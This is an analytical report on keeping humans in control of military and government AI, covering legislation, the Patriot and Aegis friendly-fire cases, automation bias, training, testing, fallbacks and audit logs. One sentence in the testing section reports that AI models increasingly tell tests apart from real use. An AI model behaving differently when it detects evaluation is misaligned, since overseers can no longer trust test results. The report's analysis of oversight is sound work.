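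Neither version is law. The House narrowly passed its bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version the same month in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a joint text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the outcome uncertain.

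Even a binding rule can allow exceptions. The Department of Homeland Security, whose agencies handle disaster relief and border control, requires human oversight of high-impact AI and forbids its staff to make arrests solely on the basis of AI output. In 2026 it gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the bans, if the law and government-wide policy allow it and the officer records the reasons (MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, objects that a waiver needs no independent review and has no expiry date. Some flexibility makes sense in a hurricane, when people could die waiting for a reviewer, but an emergency waiver could easily have an expiry date and be independently reviewed.

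### Can people do what the rules ask of them?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that these policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests people mostly can't do. He also thinks the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, because officials can answer objections by saying that a person makes the final decision.

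The experiments on human–AI teams partly support Green, but some teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, so concluding that people can't oversee AI would go too far. The evidence better supports his proposal that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before it uses an algorithm. He also wants the public to be able to review the agency's evidence. That would be difficult for a classified targeting system, though a congressional committee could review the evidence in private.

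Witnesses made a similar argument about military AI on 16 September 2026 to the Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body in the House of Representatives that holds hearings but can't write laws. Oliverio reports that they said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. The hearing didn't produce new measurements of how officers behave.

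In a sworn court declaration from June, which Just Security quotes, the Pentagon's AI chief said Maven workflows that xAI's Grok contributed to had helped deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That is an average of about one target every three minutes, which shows why speed worries the critics. Many officers could have worked in parallel, so we can't tell from the figure how long anyone spent on a single target, and none of the rules would require the Pentagon to find out.

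### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a largely automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can end up protecting the technology and the institution behind it in the same way.

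One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel went out, but the light only showed whether the controls were sending power to the valve. Much of the blame fell on the operators. An officer who approves a target from an outdated database is in a similar position if the screen doesn't show how old the entry is.

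Misplaced blame is unfair to the officer and can also make the next accident more likely. Suppose a better check on target data would take 10 units of a command's money and effort, and would prevent mistakes that would otherwise do its leaders 20 units of harm through inquiries and damaged careers. The leaders have good reason to adopt the check. But if junior officers absorb 60 per cent of the blame, the harm to the leaders falls to 8 units, less than the 10 needed for the check, so they have reason to skip it.

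In war, however, it may be more common for nobody to take much blame. After American forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, the military disciplined 16 personnel but prosecuted no one. It punished nobody for a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Crootof explains that people who cause accidents in war are not criminally liable unless they acted wilfully, and that the law gives the victims no remedy. The law also protects military contractors from liability for defective products. She thinks the high bar for war crimes is right, but wants a separate system to compensate civilians and hold institutions to account.

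### Why keep a human decision?

A human decision is worth requiring even if people often make it badly. An investigator can ask a named officer what she saw and why she approved a strike, and her answer may lead to the commander who rushed her or the office that failed to update the database. Kahn compares this to navies' rules for assigning responsibility when a ship runs aground. Without a named officer, each part of the institution could more easily blame another part, or the software.

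A person can also refuse. Soldiers have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, and officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship after taking a closer look at an AI-assisted report. An AI model can refuse too, but the Pentagon treated this as a danger in its dispute with Anthropic. If armed forces won't accept refusals from software, they need people who are free to refuse.

Requiring a human decision can also force an institution to justify what it does. Someone who must sign for a strike can ask for the evidence, and a later inquiry can examine a written answer. This argument is weaker when the person approves whatever they are sent, as some Israeli officers said they did with Lavender. But that is a reason to improve how the decision is made or approve fewer strikes, because removing the officer would leave the software's mistakes unchecked.

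### What a meaningful decision needs

An officer can make a meaningful decision only if she has information that could reveal a mistake, enough time to examine it, the competence to understand it, and the authority to refuse. A button that stops the system doesn't give her enough authority if she has to explain every refusal to a general but never has to explain an approval, because she will learn to approve.

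The table shows what each text provides. The UN draft would add training and limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, but only for autonomous weapons.

| Text | Covers decision support? | Information | Time | Competence | Authority to refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No | Clear display of the weapon's status | No minimum | Training | Procedures for switching the weapon off |
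| Political Declaration (voluntary) | Yes | Understanding of the system's limits | No minimum | Training | Ability to deactivate the system |
| EU AI Act (not military) | Yes, if high-risk | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | No minimum | Competence and training | Power to override, and authority to use it |
| Senate bill (not law) | Yes, in targeting | Understanding of the situation | No minimum | Training to question output | Power to intervene or stop |
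| House bill (not law) | Yes | Traceable records, details left to the Pentagon | No minimum | Training, details left to the Pentagon | Human intervention, details left to the Pentagon |

The lack of any minimum time matters because an officer needs all four conditions at once. Suppose that when a recommendation is wrong, she has the information to notice in 90 per cent of cases, enough time in 50 per cent, the necessary skill in 90 per cent and the willingness to refuse in 80 per cent. If these are independent, she stops about 32 per cent of wrong recommendations. Perfect training would raise that to 36 per cent. Giving her enough time in 90 per cent of cases would raise it to 58 per cent.

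Lawmakers have a good reason for not setting a minimum review time. Some targets take seconds to confirm and others take an hour, and a launcher may drive away while an officer waits for the minimum to pass. A rule could instead limit how many targets of each kind one officer may approve per shift. Commanders would then have to find more officers or strike fewer targets, which may be why none of these texts includes such a limit.

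## What must an institution do to use AI without becoming dependent on it?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed all three people on board. The US Navy's Aegis system has similar automation, but the Navy trained its crews to rely on it less. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two systems to show how an institution's rules and training can make its people over-trust a machine.

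Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and can label them as friendly or hostile. In one mode, the systems recommend a target and wait for an operator to fire, which makes them a form of decision support. In another, they fire unless an operator stops them.

### Two friendly aircraft

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, tells its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot inherited its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly jets to hit by mistake. Patriot works in much more crowded airspace, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and its apparent success made the Army complacent. The Army then cut training and used less experienced crews. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper about the dangers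 of relying on automation, but the Army did not act.

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw a British Tornado returning to base displayed as a missile heading straight for their radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer used very broad criteria, based on radar-seeking missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fit them. The jet should have answered the battery's electronic challenge with a coded reply, but its equipment had failed, probably without any warning to the aircrew. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers knew little about what else was flying. They had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had held fire, the computer would probably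 have reclassified the Tornado.

Commanders then added a safeguard by leaving Patriot in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Hawley recounts that radar interference later produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist and hit a US Navy F/A-18. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

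The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting, and none of them did any damage. It also shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, or roughly 20,500 for each one shot down, so most crews would never have seen Patriot make such a mistake, even though it made it in two of its 11 engagements.

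### What the Navy did differently

On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote, warned crews that the identification equipment might be faulty. It also told them to assume a contact was an enemy if they were short of time and got no correct reply.

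The Navy's approach has not prevented similar accidents. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes misread Aegis data. In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the cruiser's data link to other ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and the crew wrongly believed that the link and the identification system were working properly. The watch officer did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes after the first report that something was wrong. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists a lack of joint training between the cruiser and its strike group as a cause.

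Comparing the Army's Patriot with the Navy's cruisers can't prove that the Navy's approach is safer. Two wrongful shootings by each system are too few to compare, and nobody has published how often each had the chance to make such a mistake. A Patriot battery in 2003 could be almost cut off from other units, while a cruiser has a large crew and its own powerful sensors. The Defense Science Board blamed faulty identification equipment and poor data sharing as well as Patriot's largely automatic way of operating. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was not in its fully automatic mode, and a person confirmed the shot. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that the Army taught its crews not to question the machine and that this contributed to the deaths.

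An institution can also overcorrect. After the second shooting, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so the order made Patriot more or less unusable, though luckily no more missiles came.

### Testing before buying

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the military certify AI weapons before awarding a contract, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Hawley describes the same problem with the Patriot missile system. The Pentagon usually writes detailed requirements at the start and leaves most of the testing to the end, when there is little time or money to change anything.

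But he also says that designers often can't tell how well people will work with a system until a prototype exists, so a certificate based on documents alone wouldn't show this. Before choosing a supplier, the military would need to pay for prototypes and let ordinary operators use them, including on cases where the system is wrong. This would add cost and delay, and small companies might not be able to afford it.

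Suppliers often replace their language models, so an agency would have to repeat its tests after each update. Bengio and colleagues also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. The agency would therefore have to keep checking the model's work in service as well.

### Judging first, then seeing the AI's answer

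An analyst who sees the AI's label first may look only for evidence that supports it. If she has to record her own answer before the label appears, she has to examine the image herself.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to reduce over-reliance on AI with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's suggestions did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an agency that chooses software based on staff preferences may reject the safer version.

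The method can also make people stubborn, like the radiologists who usually kept their first reading of a knee scan when the AI disagreed. An agency should therefore combine it with a rule for disagreements, such as asking a colleague who has seen neither answer.

Recording an analyst's judgement before she sees the AI's label takes time, so an agency could do it for only a sample of cases. If it hid the label on 100 images a day until she had answered, it would have about 500 cases after five days. That is enough to check whether she adds anything to the AI, provided the agency later finds out which answers were correct. Repeating the test each year would also show whether her unaided accuracy was falling.

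### Evidence on the screen

The Patriot crew in Kuwait saw a symbol for a missile. A better display might have shown them that the label was based on a flight path and a missing reply, and that a jet coming in to land could have the same flight path. In Minab, the most useful fact about the school would have been the date of the last image that anyone had checked.

Facts like these help because the officer can compare them with other evidence. A model's explanation of its own answer is less dependable. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing problems. Advice from a deliberately biased AI model cut their accuracy by 11 percentage points. When they also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, their accuracy still fell by 9 points, and the difference between the two results could have been due to chance.

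Uncertainty is harder to display well. A score of 72 per cent is useful only if about 72 per cent of labels with that score turn out to be right, and the agency has to keep checking this as conditions change. To avoid showing officers too many warnings, designers could show one only when something specific has changed, such as when a new wall or entrance has appeared.

### Enough people to check

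Independent verification means that someone checks the AI's answer against evidence the AI did not use, or at least reaches their own conclusion before seeing the AI's. If the AI labelled a building from a database, the checker should start from a recent photograph. A second officer who reads the same database entry adds little, as the reviews of the school in Minab showed.

The main burden is staff time. Suppose a command wants to check 1,000 targets in a day and each check takes 30 minutes. The checks would take 500 hours of work, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. A team of 20 would have less than 10 minutes for each target.

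| Staff | Hours available | Time per target | Targets a day at 30 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 people, one eight-hour shift each | 160 | 9.6 minutes | 320 |
| 20 desks, staffed around the clock | 480 | 28.8 minutes | 960 |
| 63 people, one eight-hour shift each | 504 | 30.2 minutes | 1,008 |

A commander who hears that 20 people can run a targeting cell should ask whether that means 20 people in total or 20 on each shift. The figures also leave out meals, handovers and days off. If everyone worked five days a week in a long campaign, the command would need about 88 people to have 63 on duty every day.

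Not every target needs 30 minutes. A team of 20 could spend half an hour on each of the 200 targets nearest to homes, schools or hospitals, and would then have four and a half minutes for each of the other 800. That might be enough for tanks in open desert. But the team would rely on maps to identify the 200, and an outdated map could put a target near a school in the wrong group, so it would be wise to give a random sample of the other 800 a full check too.

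### Training on the machine's mistakes

Hawley criticises the Army for training Patriot crews with rote drills. Crews practised the correct sequence of actions but got little practice at deciding whether the system was right. The British inquiry similarly found that the crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

Hawley recommends practice on difficult cases, so that operators learn when to trust the system and when to check it. After the two Patriot shootings in 2003, the Army added similar situations to its training and taught crews to question the system's labels. But it did not lengthen the training much, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Training on known failures may therefore teach people to recognise those failures without preparing them for new ones.

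An institution cannot rely on experience alone to catch what its AI misses. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss something their automation had not flagged.

People also get worse at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Airports deal with this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. An intelligence agency could similarly plant wrong labels among the AI's own. If it gave an analyst ten a day for 20 working days, it could estimate the share they catch to within about seven percentage points.

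Planted errors would have to disappear automatically before anyone could act on them, because a strike on a false target could kill someone. They would be safer to use in intelligence analysis than in a live targeting cell.

Hawley says the Army's career system moves operators to other jobs before they become truly proficient. Keeping them longer would build expertise, but an officer who stays with one machine for six years may lose promotions to colleagues who have moved between jobs.

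### Practising without the AI

An institution needs two kinds of exercise, one to test whether its staff can still work without AI and one to test whether they notice when the AI is wrong.

In one type of exercise, staff do the work with the AI switched off, preferably without notice. This keeps their skills in use and shows how much they can still do. Nobody has established how often intelligence or planning staff need this practice, but pilots in the 1971 experiment lost a significant amount of their cognitive skill in four months, so once a year is probably not often enough. One day a month would take up about 5 per cent of working days.

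In the other test, the AI stays on, but the organisers give it old images or a false report. The staff pass if they notice. An office could do well with the AI switched off and still fail this test, because people pay closer attention when they know they are working without it.

Neither exercise will reproduce a war. Hawley points out that people are hard to train for the extreme situations where they are most likely to have to step in. Exercises can at least expose basic weaknesses, such as a fallback map that nobody can find.

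### A fallback that people know when to use

A fallback plan needs a reliable way to tell people when to use it. The Tornado's crew had a procedure for flying with failed identification equipment, but they could not use it because they did not know that the equipment had failed. The Gettysburg's crew likewise thought their systems were working.

After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every crew test their aircraft's identification system with a controller after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every type of failure. A headquarters could similarly test its AI every morning on 50 old cases with known answers. If a system that usually gets 45 right got only 30, the staff would know to stop relying on it. A fall from 45 to 43 could easily be chance, so the test would catch sudden failures better than slow decline.

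The plan must also specify what the staff will stop doing. A cell that handles 1,000 targets a day with AI can't handle nearly as many by hand, and if the commander still expects 1,000, people will skip checks. It is better to agree in advance which targets can wait. Switching to manual work should also be simple. The standby order in 2003 was a fallback of a kind, and it failed partly because the officer's meaning of "ready" was different from the machine's.

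### A second supplier

A second AI supplier protects an institution if the first goes bankrupt, withdraws a faulty model or falls out with the government, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. It gives much less protection against mistakes, because models from different companies often make the same ones.

An institution that keeps a second AI model as a backup has to test both models, connect both to its data and train people on both. A contract for a second model that nobody has used may help little in the first week of a war. The institution can use the second model for real work one day a week. A cheaper option is to keep its own data, instructions and test cases in a form that any model can use, which makes switching faster, though not instant.

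### Records for later investigators

The Royal Air Force could explain the loss of the Tornado in detail because investigators had the jet's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from both countries. The Defense Science Board reviewed all the friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot and said there was often too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong.

A useful log for an AI-assisted decision would record which version of the model ran, what evidence it used, what the officer saw, which documents she opened, how long she spent and what she decided. With such logs, the Pentagon could find out how long officers spend on each target in Maven. Auditors could also spot gradual changes, such as an office that rejected 10 per cent of the AI's recommendations in January and 1 per cent in June. The drop could mean that the AI had improved or that people had stopped checking,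 and auditors could find out which by re-examining a sample of the decisions.

Logs are cheap to store, but they create other problems. An enemy who stole them would learn which decoys had worked. Officers may open documents without reading them if they know the system counts how many they open. Someone also has to study the logs before anything goes wrong, and that work is easy to cut from a budget.

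### Marking AI-written intelligence

American intelligence agencies already have standards for sources. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumptions. Directive 206 requires them to cite sources in finished analysis. Both predate the use of chatbots in intelligence work, but an agency could extend them by requiring analysts to state in each report which conclusions came from a model, what material the model was given and who checked the result against the originals.

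With such marking, the report on the Chinese ship might have said that a chatbot had inferred the cargo from a manifest and that nobody had confirmed it. Officers would probably have asked for confirmation before launching aircraft. Marking would also help readers notice when two reports that seem to agree come from the same model and the same intercepted message.

A general "AI-assisted" label would do little good, because almost every report would soon carry it. Readers need to know whether the model corrected the spelling, translated a document or judged what was on a ship. But a more detailed label takes longer to write, and an analyst in a hurry may leave it out or let the AI fill it in.

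It is hard to say which agencies now require AI output to be marked, because there are no common rules for verifying it. In October 2024, the Biden administration barred national-security agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output without a clear warning to readers. Because of the word "solely", an analyst who rewrote one paragraph could argue that the rule no longer covered the report. It is unclear whether the rule still applies, and individual agencies may have their own classified or internal rules.

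### A smaller headquarters

All these measures take staff time, but armed forces are also tempted to cut staff because of AI. The War on the Rocks essay, from October 2026, proposes selective cuts. A headquarters would shrink the part that produces information, such as briefing slides and routine summaries, and largely keep the part that coordinates that information and is accountable for it. Officers would spend less time building an analysis and more time questioning it. The essay recommends that the Pentagon try this in one headquarters first.

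Militaries have good reasons to want smaller staffs. A smaller staff needs less equipment and sends fewer radio signals, so it is harder for drones to find and easier to move. It also has less to coordinate. Ten sections that must all agree have 45 pairs of plans to reconcile, while six have 15.

The main objection is that spare staff are a reserve. The essay itself accepts that having several people who can do the same job helps a headquarters survive a cut network or the loss of a section chief. If three officers can each plan fuel deliveries, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of being killed, ill or out of contact, the headquarters has less than a 1 per cent chance of losing all three. With only one such officer, the risk is 20 per cent. But if all three sit in the same large, easily found tent, one missile could kill them together, so a smaller and more scattered staff might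 be safer.

The proposal would also cut many of the posts where future experts learn their trade. A headquarters could keep some of these posts for training, even if AI can do the work more cheaply, and accept smaller savings.

A fair trial would give the reduced headquarters and a full-sized one the same problems, then cut the network halfway through and feed both false data. It should also count the officers needed for checking, exercises and audits, because a headquarters that leaves them out may look efficient but will need them later. The Pentagon should keep the old posts open until it has the results, since replacing an experienced officer takes years.
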